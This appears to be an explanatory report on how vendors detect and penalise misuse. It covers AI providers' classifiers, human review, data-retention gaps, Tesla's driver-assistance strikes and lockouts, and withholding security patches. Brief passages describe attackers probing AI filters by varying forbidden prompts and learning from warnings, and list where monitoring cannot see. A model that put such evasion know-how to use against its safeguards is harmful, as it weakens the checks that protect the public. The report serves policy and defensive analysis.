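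Anthropic has been more forthcoming about one classifier, which it built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to detect people seeking help with nuclear weapons. In a test on hundreds of synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, whereas Anthropic acknowledges that nuclear conversations of any kind are rare in real use. The lack of false alarms is also weak evidence if the test included few harmless prompts. For example, if there were 100, the true rate of false alarms on similar conversations could still be as high as about 3%.

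In live use, the classifier raised false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic's summarising system then processed the flagged exchanges together and correctly identified these as harmless. This is good evidence that a second check with more context can remove mistakes, but Anthropic did not publish the rate of false alarms in live use.

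Human raters judged 96% of the summarising system's summaries of single exchanges accurate enough to assess harm, and 98% complete enough. These figures measure the quality of the summaries, not the share of accusations that were correct. Sumers and colleagues also compared the system's harm ratings for whole accounts with human judgements, but gave no numbers. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, but appeals are only a partial check because some wrongly banned users never file one.

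### Choosing between a warning, a suspension and a ban

A raw flag in the illustrative example is right less than 9% of the time, so it justifies only measures that do very little harm to an innocent person. The vendor might pause the answer, send the request to a weaker model or issue a warning. A warning gives careless users a chance to stop and legitimate users a chance to explain. It also alerts a determined attacker, which is a reason to withhold it during an investigation.

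After review, a short suspension is easier to defend. About 500 legitimate users would still lose access, but only temporarily. If the vendor banned the same accounts, more than a third of the bans would indefinitely penalize people who had done nothing wrong.

The certainty a vendor needs also depends on the harm. Banning every flagged account in the example would make sense only if stopping one misuser were worth more than ten wrongful bans. That is hard to believe of a spammer but may be true of someone trying to make a biological weapon. Even then, the vendor can block the answers at once and freeze the account until a person reviews it, which gives most of the protection of an immediate ban and is much easier to undo.

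Before banning an account, the vendor should seek further evidence of a different kind. If a second team as accurate as the first reviewed the upheld cases, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first team's, about 97% of the accounts upheld by both teams would belong to misusers, but 230 of the original 1,000 misusers would escape. In practice the mistakes would often be related, because two reviewers who read the same transcript of a penetration tester's work can easily misunderstand it in the same way. Finding the account's email address in a phishing campaign would add much stronger evidence than a second reading of the same chat.

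Repeated flags do not always establish misuse. Someone who ignores three clear warnings about generating spam probably intends to misuse the system, but a classifier may flag a security researcher every working day only because their job resembles misuse. A system that simply counts violations will eventually ban that researcher unless a person judges each violation before it counts.

### Where monitoring is limited

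Some business customers have zero data retention, an agreement under which the vendor does not normally store their prompts or the model's answers. The vendor can still run a classifier on each request, and Anthropic keeps the classifier's results under such agreements. But if the classifier passes an exchange as harmless, the vendor cannot review it when a later one raises suspicion. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation could be innocent, but together they may point to an attack.

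Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' data retention for its strongest models, which it decided were too dangerous to run without records. The rule applies even to most customers who previously had no retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. The company expected the rule to be unpopular and admitted that it could lose business to competitors that did not adopt a similar one.

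Anthropic has since worked with more than 100 customers to develop an alternative. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the customer can keep the records in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of these records for serious misuse, including signs of stolen passwords, and sends alerts to the customer's own staff, so Anthropic's employees don't need to read anything. The customer's staff know their colleagues' jobs and can probably clear a false alarm faster than an outsider could. The arrangement should work well against a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen login. It is weaker if the customer itself is misusing the model, because the customer would then be reviewing its own conduct.

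OpenAI previewed a similar system in August 2026. According to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide on enforcement. The customer gets the full alert and may share the content to appeal. Unless the customer does so, OpenAI would have to act on something close to a raw flag.

Retention rules have exceptions that an assessor could easily miss. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lets the company keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with zero retention.

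When a customer runs a model through another company's cloud, the developer may have no records to examine. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. AWS stores any retained prompts and answers itself and does not share them with the model's developer, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS may look for breaches of the developer's rules as well as its own, so the developer depends on AWS to notice misuse of its model. Customers who qualify for Anthropic's new safeguards programme can also use the covered models on Bedrock with no retention until 31 December 2026. For one group of Amazon's own models, detection is entirely automated and no human reviews the prompts or answers, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. This protects privacy but removes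 the human review that raised accuracy from 9% to 63% in the example.

Devices that stay offline vary in how well they can detect misuse. A car can use its own sensors and software to detect inattention and lock out driver assistance without a connection, though the manufacturer may not learn about the incident until the car reconnects or goes in for repair, if the record survives. A robot such as Spot usually has no way to recognise that its owner is using it to frighten people, so the manufacturer depends on witnesses, videos and news reports. The developer of an open-weight model gets no record of how downloaded copies are used.

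These gaps also affect any vendor that reserves updates for customers with a clean record, because a customer the vendor cannot monitor will nearly always have one.

### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor, such as an auditor or a regulator, needs more than a description of the vendor's methods. The most useful evidence would be:

- The written standard for each penalty, including how much evidence it requires and who can impose it.
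- Error rates from live use, with the number of cases behind them. The vendor should break these down by type of misuse and by language. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier moderation model had limited support for languages other than English, and an average would hide a weakness like that.
- The proportion of flags that reviewers uphold, and the proportion of bans that no person reviewed. The assessor could also have two reviewers judge the same cases separately and count how often they disagree.
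- An estimate of how much misuse the vendor misses. One way to get this is to plant test accounts. Anthropic's nuclear classifier caught some of the company's own testers, who did not know that it was running, and this is more convincing than a test on prompts that its designers had written.
- A random selection of closed cases, with the evidence that the vendor had when it decided. Anthropic logs every occasion on which a reviewer opens a conversation retained under its 30-day rule, and reviewers cannot alter the log. An assessor could use it to check whether anyone read the conversations before a ban.
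- The share of all use that the vendor cannot monitor fully, because of zero retention, another company's cloud or offline devices. A low rate of detected misuse says nothing about that share.
- For cars, the original sensor readings and any video, so that the assessor can check whether the driver really was inattentive.
- The definitions behind any published totals. In its EU figures for 2025, OpenAI put some warnings in the category for suspensions, so anyone who took that category literally would overestimate how many people lost access.

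## Strikes and timed suspensions: the evidence from driver assistance

Driver assistance is the best-measured case of people losing access for misuse. A car can respond to an inattentive driver within seconds, and researchers have filmed drivers over several weeks as their cars warned them and sometimes disabled a feature. Most of the evidence, however, concerns one manufacturer, Tesla.

The systems in question steer and control speed, and misuse of them mostly means inattention, from reading messages to falling asleep.

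### From reminder to lockout

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, describe how Tesla's Autopilot responded in 2021 and 2022 when the steering wheel sensor registered no force from the driver's hands:

1. The screen showed a small icon of grey hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and a request to turn the wheel slightly. There was no sound. This stage could last about 15 seconds.
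2. The hands turned red, the light flashed faster and the car sounded one short tone. This stage could last about ten seconds.
3. The car sounded two short tones, which soon became continuous.
4. The car slowed down, and the screen announced that automatic steering was unavailable for the rest of the drive. This was the lockout.

A driver could end the sequence before the lockout by nudging the wheel, turning a scroll button on it or pressing a stalk. Autopilot could skip stages, and three times in the study it went straight from the silent reminder to the lockout. The longest sequence lasted 37.9 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h would travel about 1.3 km.

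Carmakers begin with a gentle alert because a sudden alarm can annoy drivers or startle them into swerving. They add sound because someone who is looking away will not see an icon. Slowing the car makes any crash less severe and puts pressure on a driver who is ignoring the alerts. The lockout stops that driver from switching the system straight back on.

The severity of a lockout depends heavily on how much of the trip remains. A driver five minutes from home loses almost nothing, but one starting a long journey may have to steer by hand for hours, unless they park and begin a new drive. Lockouts also have no lasting effect unless the carmaker keeps a count of them.

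### Tesla's strike rules

Tesla counts lockouts for ignored warnings, which it calls "strikeouts", and suspends access for days after enough of them. It first used these suspensions for the test version of Full Self-Driving. They originally had no fixed end, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla Reduces FSD Beta 'Jail' Sentence*. In late 2022, Tesla set the penalty for five forced disengagements at about two weeks, InsideEVs reported.

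A recall extended suspensions to ordinary Autopilot. In December 2023, after a long investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, Tesla recalled about two million cars. It acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Recall 23V-838 was a software update, so few owners had to visit a garage. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

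- an optional way of switching Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk, to reduce confusion about which functions were active
- stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera
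- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in two models

NHTSA also describes "strikes," three of which make one strikeout. A strike could follow an escalated alert or frequent warnings for inattention, though other conditions might apply. Tesla's manuals do not mention this three-strike count and describe a strikeout only as the result of a driver ignoring several warnings.

Tesla has since kept the week-long suspension but made strikeouts easier to clear. Major software updates used to reset every driver's count, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Lowers Autopilot and FSD Strike Forgiveness Window to 3.5 Days* (2025). In 2024, Tesla instead began removing one strikeout for every seven days without another, according to the release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2024.9.5*. It cut that period to 3.5 days in September 2025.

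| Period | Strikeouts before suspension | Length | How strikeouts clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022, Full Self-Driving test version | 5 | About two weeks | Major updates reset the count |
| December 2023 recall, Autopilot | 3 or 5, depending on the camera | One week | Not stated in NHTSA's letter |
| Spring 2024 | 3 or 5 | About one week | One for every 7 days without another |
| 2026 | 5, or 3 on some older cars | One week | After 3.5 days without another |

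The 2026 rules are in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, part of the US edition of Tesla's owner's manual. Five strikeouts suspend Full Self-Driving, automatic parking and Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. The driver keeps cruise control and safety features such as emergency braking. The touchscreen shows how many strikeouts remain. The limit is three for Model S cars built from 2012 to 2020, which sense the driver's hands through the steering wheel. The stricter limit makes sense, because a hand on the wheel is weaker evidence of attention than a camera's view of the face.

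Practice may differ from the manual. InsideEVs' *Tesla Revokes Man’s Full Self-Driving For 5 Days* reports that in October 2025 one owner's screen showed a five-day suspension, and that his monthly subscription charge continued during it.

The short forgiveness period makes the rule more lenient than "five strikes" suggests. A driver who is locked out once every four days clears each strikeout before the next, and so could be locked out about 90 times a year without being suspended. Under the seven-day period, a driver could avoid suspension only by spacing lockouts more than a week apart, which allows about 45 a year. In practice, the suspension targets people who are locked out several times in quick succession.

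### Fourteen new drivers over a month

The most detailed evidence on how drivers respond comes from a study by Mueller and colleagues, a joint project of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research body. The researchers lent 2020 Tesla Model 3 cars to 14 volunteers for a month each. The volunteers, 12 of them men, were aged 25 to 58, and none had used partial automation before. After 90 minutes of training, the volunteers used the cars as their own while cameras recorded their faces, hands, screens and the road ahead.

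The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings. All but 72 ended at the silent first stage. Sixteen of those 72 escalated to a lockout. One driver had 12 of the lockouts, and three others had the remaining four. At the time, Autopilot judged attention only by the steering sensor, not the cabin camera. The study took place before the recall, so the only penalty was a lockout for that trip.

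| Week | First-stage reminders | Reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalations | Escalations per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 793 | 262 | 38 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 866 | 284 | 17 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,023 | 328 | 8 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1,104 | 331 | 9 | 1.5 | 1 |

The rates come from a statistical model that accounts for differences between drivers, so they differ from raw counts divided by miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, first-stage reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% (95% confidence interval: 15% to 38%). Escalations fell by 64%, with a much wider interval of 23% to 83%.

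Meanwhile, the drivers became less attentive around the reminders. The researchers examined each reminder together with the ten seconds before and after it. By the fourth week, the share of this time that drivers spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The share spent looking away from both the road and the car's screen rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities such as eating or using a phone. Once a reminder ended, drivers took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner than in the first week.

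### Deterrence and gaming

The drivers changed their behaviour enough to avoid the alarms and the lockout, as they would if deterred, but largely by learning how long they could look away and what the sensor would accept. A driver who reads a message, nudges the wheel when the blue light flashes and goes back to the message has complied with the system without paying attention to the road. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, blamed how the system trains drivers. He said in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that they had learned that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

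Some of the fall in escalations may have had nothing to do with attention. At least one hand was already touching the wheel in just over half of the first-stage reminders where the driver's hands were visible. The same was true at the start of eight of the nine lockouts with usable footage. The sensor can miss a light grip, so some drivers got warnings while doing roughly what Tesla asked. The share of all alerts that began with a hand on the wheel fell from 80% in the first week to 43% in the fourth. The newcomers had probably learned to move the wheel enough for the sensor to detect their hands, which would reduce escalations even if nobody feared a lockout.

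Reaction times also support this. In both the first week and the fourth, drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put one back, but they became much less likely to let the whole reminder run out.

It is hard to tell whether the volunteers drove more safely as a result. They had fewer of the longest lapses of attention, and long lapses are more dangerous than short ones. But they had more lapses overall, and IIHS points out that when short lapses become frequent enough, the moments of attention between them are of little use. The volunteers also drove much too short a distance for a comparison of crash rates.

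The study provides only limited evidence about lockouts. Four of 14 people were locked out, which is compatible with a true share of 8% to 58% among similar new users. Three-quarters of the lockouts happened to one driver, so the fall from nine a week to one mostly reflects how that driver learned. The researchers had no usable eye data for 11 of the 16 lockouts. Mueller and colleagues conclude that slowdowns and lockouts effectively deter excessive misuse. But ten of the 14 drivers were never locked out, and we cannot tell how much the threat of a lockout influenced them because no comparison group received the same reminders without it.

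A month may be too short for habits to settle, and the drivers were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot. Experienced owners may behave differently.

The study does show that an alarm and a slowdown alone are not always enough to make drivers stop using the system. Three of the four people who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on, two of them within two seconds at least once. They may have missed the message on the screen or not understood it, but without the lockout they would have gone straight back to the system they had just misused.

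Under Tesla's later strike rule, the driver with 12 lockouts would probably have been suspended within days. Nine lockouts occurred in the first week, and the other drivers had only four in total, so this driver must have had at least five that week. The other 13 drivers each had at most two in the month and would have kept their access, including any who had learned to answer each reminder and look away again. If frequent warnings also counted, as NHTSA's letter suggests, some of them could have been suspended too.

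A companion study, described by IIHS, found the same pattern of adaptation in Volvo drivers as in Tesla drivers. For four weeks, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with the Pilot Assist system. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than off, and were distracted more than 30% of the time while using it. Two groups of drivers grew more distracted during the month. A third group, whose cars had updated attention reminders, did not. The researchers could not say whether the update was responsible, partly because they had recruited that group differently.

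### What drivers think of lockouts

IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users of Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Only Autopilot and Super Cruise had lockouts. About 40% of the surveyed users of those two systems said that the system had at some point switched off while they were driving and would not turn back on. Some of them were describing an ordinary temporary interruption, so the share who had actually been locked out is lower.

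Slightly more than half of the owners who reported a lockout found it irritating. But once the researchers explained what lockouts were for, most respondents agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer. This suggests that a carmaker can use lockouts without losing most of its customers' goodwill, especially if it explains them. The survey is weaker evidence of how people react during a lockout, since respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a safety feature in a survey.

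The journalist Timothy B. Lee was in his third hour of testing Full Self-Driving in San Francisco when he heard a loud beep and lost automatic steering for the rest of the drive. He found the driver monitoring annoying but thought it might be necessary for testing such software safely (Lee, 2024, *A Tesla Model Y put me in the self-driving penalty box*).

The survey also found that 53% of Super Cruise users and 42% of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 12% of ProPILOT users. Super Cruise and Autopilot, the two systems with lockouts, were also more capable or more boldly marketed, and their owners differed in age and sex, so the gap doesn't show that lockouts encourage complacency. But many of these drivers clearly didn't understand what their cars could not do, despite the lockouts.

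### NHTSA's review of the recall

NHTSA had investigated Autopilot before the recall and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to have played a part. It concluded that, in some circumstances, Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. On 25 April 2024 it closed that investigation and opened another, recall query RQ24009, to check whether Tesla's remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) puts the number of cars covered at 2,031,220.

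By then, the agency had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. In nine, the car struck a vehicle, object or person in its path. In six, it lost traction on a slippery road. In the other five, the driver accidentally moved the wheel, which cancelled automatic steering but left cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody was steering.

These figures show that serious problems remained, but they don't measure how much the remedy helped. NHTSA published no crash rates per mile for cars with and without the remedy, and called its analysis preliminary. Suspending inattentive drivers could plausibly prevent some of the nine frontal crashes. It would do little to prevent skids on wet roads, and the crashes after an accidental override have more to do with confusing controls than with persistent misuse.

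The agency's engineers also tested when the warnings began. With the cabin camera covered, they found no difference between the old and new software. The recall might therefore give no earlier warning to a driver who covered the camera or whose car had none. The test does not show how well the remedy worked when the camera had a clear view of the driver's face.

Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy". Two of NHTSA's other findings support this well. On cars already on the road, the single-pull control was off by default, and owners who turned it on could turn it off again at will. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after releasing it. The week-long suspension was a more substantial change, but nobody outside the company could say whether it worked.

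NHTSA asked for data that would help answer this. It demanded the number and dates of strikes, strikeouts and suspensions for every car, weekly totals, and the miles driven with and without Autopilot. For each crash, it wanted to know how many strikes the car had at the time and how long before the collision the last warning appeared. It also asked Tesla to explain why it had chosen a one-week suspension, whether it had tested the idea on people, and whether it had predicted how many crashes would be avoided. Tesla had until 1 July 2024 to reply and faced fines of up to about $136 million if it did not.

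An investigator could use these records to compare drivers' warnings per mile before and after a suspension. But drivers are suspended after an unusually bad run, so they would tend to improve somewhat even without the suspension. A fairer comparison might be between drivers who just reached the limit and drivers who stopped one strikeout short.

NHTSA does not appear to have published either this analysis or a decision closing the query, which is probably still open. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, had received the software update by the January 2026 report. Few owners seem to have refused an update that made misuse harder.

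Doubts about the monitoring continue. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a member of Congress asked NHTSA in September 2026 whether it works, after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep at the wheel. These cases don't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that some drivers fall asleep without the system stopping them promptly.

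Tesla publishes more reassuring figures. Its *Article 39*, which supports its case for approval in Europe, reports that drivers had received an attention warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes under Full Self-Driving. That still amounts to nearly 13 million lane changes. The figure also depends on accurate monitoring, because a distracted driver whom the camera misses counts as attentive.

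### The European rules

UN Regulation 171 sets common requirements for driver assistance in the countries that apply it, which include the European Union's members but not the United States. It tightens an older rule, Regulation 79, under which a car could travel for a minute, or two kilometres at 120 km/h, with no one holding the wheel before the system switched off.

*New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024) described the draft requirements that countries were about to vote on. The car had to warn drivers after five seconds with their hands off the wheel, or after ten if it could confirm that they were watching the road, and add a sound ten seconds later. It also had to monitor where drivers were looking, warn them after five seconds of looking away, and give a stronger warning three seconds after that. Mütze, who works for the European Transport Safety Council,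 welcomed most of the draft but thought five seconds of looking away was much too long, citing research that glances of more than two seconds away from the road at least double the risk of a crash or near-crash.

The regulation requires manufacturers to have a way of keeping the system off for the rest of the drive after repeated or prolonged inattention. Tesla's week-long suspension goes further. The Dutch edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* has the same five-strikeout limit as the American one, and drivers must also watch a video and pass a short quiz before they can use it. This gives them fair notice of the rules, though passing the quiz doesn't mean they will follow them.

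Tesla has sought exemptions from existing rules to bring Full Self-Driving to Europe, including for lane changes initiated by the car and hands-free highway driving without prompts to hold the wheel. Hands-free driving makes the driver-monitoring camera much more important, since the steering wheel no longer provides a regular check. Popa reports that European approval rests on a safety file that Tesla asked the authorities to keep sealed, so outsiders cannot examine how well the camera catches inattentive drivers.

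### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have long found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Daniel Nagin, whose reviews of this research are widely cited, emphasizes this and sees little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters more crime. People who do not expect to be caught have little reason to care how severe the penalty is.

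Some of this seems to carry over to cars. Autopilot's first reminder was mild, but it came quickly and reliably when the sensor detected no hands on the wheel. Drivers adapted to it within a week or two, most of them without ever receiving the harsher penalty. This is what we would expect if prompt, predictable consequences mattered more than severe ones.

But although drivers could be almost sure that the car would detect a lack of force on the wheel, they could be much less sure that it would detect them reading a message with one hand resting there. They changed the behaviour that the car could measure. Making a warning more certain helps only if the sensor measures something close to the danger, which is the main argument for monitoring the driver's eyes as well as the wheel.

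Sleeping drivers are an even clearer exception, because a penalty cannot deter someone who is asleep. The threat of a suspension may persuade a tired person not to set off, but once they have fallen asleep, only an alarm or a controlled stop can help.

Hardly anyone has tested whether the severity of a penalty affects drivers' behaviour. Tesla has cut its suspension from about two weeks to one and made strikeouts clear faster, so it has the records to compare different penalties. But it also changed its monitoring over the same period. The 2024 update that introduced weekly forgiveness made the cabin camera the main way of judging attention in Full Self-Driving. Even with full access to the data, researchers would struggle to attribute a change in behaviour to the length of the suspension alone.

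A stricter regime may also push drivers into other risky behaviour. The enthusiast site TeslaMagz reports in *Tesla Autopilot Strike* that some drivers were turning Full Self-Driving off to use their phones or change the music without risking a strike, and gives this as Tesla's reason for forgiving strikeouts sooner. If so, the threat of a strike discouraged misuse of the system but made their driving less safe, because they were now distracted with no assistance. The site offers no figures, and a faster reset is an indirect solution, since a driver who wants to avoid a strike today still has a reason to switch the system off.

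AI providers can warn users as quickly as the cars warn drivers, but not as reliably. A determined attacker can also use immediate warnings to learn what triggers the filter, much as the drivers learned how often to nudge the wheel. The car studies therefore support quick, mild responses to careless users much better than they support any particular penalty for determined attackers.

### Choosing a threshold, a length and a reset

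A designer must first decide what counts as a strike. Counting only lockouts is cautious, because a driver must ignore several warnings to get one, but it misses drivers who respond to every reminder and immediately look away again. Mueller and colleagues suggest considering how often alerts occur, how far they escalate and how recent the last one was. This would work better with a camera than with the steering sensor they studied, because many drivers would have collected strikes with a hand on the wheel if each reminder had counted towards a suspension.

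The threshold can also vary with the danger. In an informal test in 2026, Teslarati found that Full Self-Driving allowed less distraction when the driver chose one of its faster driving styles. One reviewer's impressions are weak evidence of how the software works, but a stricter threshold at higher speed is sensible because the driver has less time to correct a mistake.

Strikes should count against the individual driver where possible. Tesla's apply to the car, so a strikeout caused by "another driver of your vehicle" counts against everyone who shares it. A parent could lose the feature for a week because their teenager used a phone while driving. The car already has a cabin camera and driver profiles, so a manufacturer could probably record strikes separately for each driver. However, recognising faces would raise privacy concerns, and an owner could put their own strikes on a second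 profile that nobody else uses.

There is no good evidence that a week's suspension deters drivers more than a day's. A week might affect ten of a commuter's journeys but only one or two of a weekend driver's, so a penalty measured in days falls unevenly. It seems reasonable to begin with a short suspension and lengthen it for drivers who are soon suspended again. This limits the harm to drivers flagged by mistake, and would produce useful evidence if the manufacturer compared different lengths. Permanent removal is better kept for deliberate tampering, such as fitting a device that imitates a driver's hands. Tesla reserves the right to remove access permanently for such tampering, but some owners have complained that their cars falsely detected a device.

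Miles of attentive driving would be a better basis than days for clearing strikes. Under the rule as worded in Tesla's manual, a strikeout clears after 3.5 days without another, so a driver can leave the car parked from Monday to Friday and return to a cleaner record without having shown any improvement. Resetting everyone's count with a software update is worse, because the timing then depends on the release schedule. It helps to show drivers how many strikes remain, as Tesla does, even though some may treat the remaining ones as an allowance.

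### Withdrawing a feature in motion

A driver who has not responded to several alarms may be unconscious, so the car cannot simply stop steering. Most systems keep the car in its lane while it slows, and some also make an emergency call. If a Tesla driver does not take over, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop.

Stopping can also be dangerous, because other drivers may expect the car to keep moving. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, so we do not know whether inattention contributed to them. A car that can safely change lanes should move to the shoulder, if there is one, before stopping. Tesla's manual describes Full Self-Driving pulling over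 at the end of a trip, but for an unresponsive driver it mentions only slowing to a stop.

Removing only part of a system can be dangerous too. In the five crashes after an accidental override, the car stopped steering but kept its speed. A driver who does not notice the change may assume the car is still following the road. During a drive, it is safer to end steering and speed control together, with a loud warning, once the driver has shown they are in control. A suspended driver can have cruise control back on the next trip, because they will know from the start that they must steer.

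The warning should not draw the driver's eyes away from the road. During Autopilot's silent reminders, the time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77% to 56%, mostly because they looked at the central screen. Sound, vibration or a display close to the windscreen would avoid some of this distraction.

A longer suspension has no such urgency. The car can finish the current lockout, wait until it is parked to notify the driver that the feature will be unavailable for some days, and keep emergency braking and other protective features on throughout.

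## Whether to withhold safety fixes from misusers

Tesla leaves emergency braking on when it suspends a driver's other features, because the brakes also protect people outside the car. Withholding a safety fix from a misuser may also harm other people, though less visibly, because the misuser's product stays easy to attack.

Some safety fixes protect the user, for example by stopping a stranger from reading their files. Others restrain the user, for example by making a chatbot refuse more requests for malware, or by making a car check more often that the driver is watching the road. Withholding a fix can punish misusers only if the fix protects them, because they would be glad to go without one that restrains them.

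Most research on withholding safety fixes concerns packaged software, whose makers have long had to decide whether to send security patches to people with pirated copies. Pirates have failed to pay, but many use the software harmlessly, so they are not misusers in the usual sense. But an unpatched computer is equally easy to attack whether its owner pirated the software or misused it.

### How one unpatched user endangers others

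In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands a ransom, struck more than 200,000 unpatched computers. The next month NotPetya spread through the same flaw and cost one shipping company, Maersk, between $200 million and $300 million. August, Dao and Kim (2018) use these attacks in *Market Segmentation and Software Security* to show why one user's decision to patch affects others. Criminals also use captured machines to send spam and flood websites with traffic, which harms even people who patched promptly.

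In their model, an unpatched user's chance of being hit by a spreading attack is πu, where π is the probability that an attack appears and u is the share of all users who are unpatched. Suppose π is 50%. If 10% of users are unpatched, each of them has a 5% chance of being hit, and the attack is expected to hit 0.5% of all users. If 20% are unpatched, each has a 10% chance, and the attack is expected to hit 2% of all users. Doubling the number of unpatched users quadruples the expected number of users hit, so refusing patches to a large group is much more dangerous than refusing them to a few people.

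August and colleagues propose that the vendor charge extra for the right to decline updates and give a discount to customers who accept them automatically, which is almost the opposite of withholding. In their model, this greatly reduces the number of unpatched users and raises the vendor's profit. But it can leave society worse off when automatic updates are already cheap and easy, partly because the pricing drives some people to stop using the software.

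### When withholding patches pays the vendor

A vendor that refuses patches to pirates makes the pirated copy worse, which may persuade some of them to buy. It also gives attackers more easy targets. Rahman, Kannan and Tawarmalani (2006), in *The Countervailing Incentive of Restricted Patch Distribution*, model the two effects together:

1. The government decides how hard to pursue pirates. Its effort, α, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (no piracy survives).
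2. The vendor, which has no competitors, sets a price p and a patch quality x, where x = 1 means that the patch stops every attack. It also decides whether pirates can have the patch.
3. An attacker chooses how much effort to make, which determines β, the chance of finding a way in.
4. Each user either buys the software or pirates it. Users differ in how much they value it, from 0 up to 1, and v is the value to a particular user.

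A buyer gets (1 − β(1 − x))v − p. A pirate gets (1 − α)(1 − β(1 − x))v with the patch and only (1 − α)(1 − β)v without it.

The attacker's effort depends on how many machines are exposed. If M is the cost of attacking and everyone gets the patch, the attacker's best choice is β = 1 − 2M/(1 − x). If only buyers get the patch, it is β = 1 − 2M/(1 − x(1 − s²)), where s is the share of users who pirate. The table uses made-up numbers for one case. M is 0.05, the patch stops 80% of attacks, 60% of users pirate and the government makes little effort (α = 0.1). For simplicity, both columns use the same share of pirates.

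| | Patch for everyone | Patch for buyers only |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's chance of finding a way in | 50% | 80% |
| Share of the software's value a buyer keeps, before paying | 90% | 84% |
| Share a pirate keeps | 81% | 18% |
| Advantage of buying, before paying | 9 points | 66 points |

Withholding the patch from pirates also raises paying customers' risk of a break-in from 10% to 16%, because unpatched copies attract more attacks. But the vendor can charge much more, since the pirated copy is now nearly worthless. If the government were already pursuing pirates hard (α = 0.8), withholding the patch would increase the advantage of buying only from 72 points to 80, which might not make up for the harm to customers.

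Rahman and colleagues find that a software vendor earns more by restricting a patch to paying customers when the government does little about piracy, and more by patching everyone when enforcement is strong. Under weak enforcement, a vendor that restricts the patch also makes a better one. They find that society does best with moderate enforcement and a requirement to patch everyone. They count the benefits to pirates as well as to buyers and the vendor, but leave out the cost of enforcement. Where enforcement is too expensive, restriction can be better for society, because hardly anyone would pay for software that they could pirate with little risk of punishment and keep patched.

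August and Tunca (2008), in *Let the Pirates Patch?*, ask the same question and find that refusing patches to pirates can earn the vendor more in any of three situations:

- the security risk is high and enforcement against piracy is weak
- many potential customers are inclined to pirate
- few are inclined to pirate, but enforcement is strong.

If patching is easy enough, the vendor earns most by letting everyone patch. Automatic updates have made patching much easier for ordinary users since 2008, which strengthens the case for an open policy even on purely commercial grounds.

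The vendor's interest can differ sharply from society's. August and Tunca show that a vendor can restrict patches instead of investing in security, and that this can considerably harm society. They also find that open patching can be best for society when enforcement is weak, and restriction when it is strong. This is nearly the reverse of what Rahman and colleagues found. The results may differ because Rahman and colleagues let the attacker respond to the vendor's policy and assume that everyone who can get a patch installs it. A government would be unwise to base a rule on either model alone.

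Restriction may not even reduce piracy. Kannan, Rahman and Tawarmalani's *Economic and Policy Implications of Restricted Patch Distribution* uses a later version of their model to show that a vendor may respond to the wider gap between legal and pirated copies by raising its price. It then sells to fewer people, and there may be more pirates than if everyone could get the patch.

The commercial argument for withholding fixes is even weaker for misusers than for pirates. A vendor gains from refusing patches to pirates mainly because some of them then become customers. A misuser is often a customer already, so the vendor has no sale to gain and must justify withholding fixes by its effect on the misuser's behaviour.

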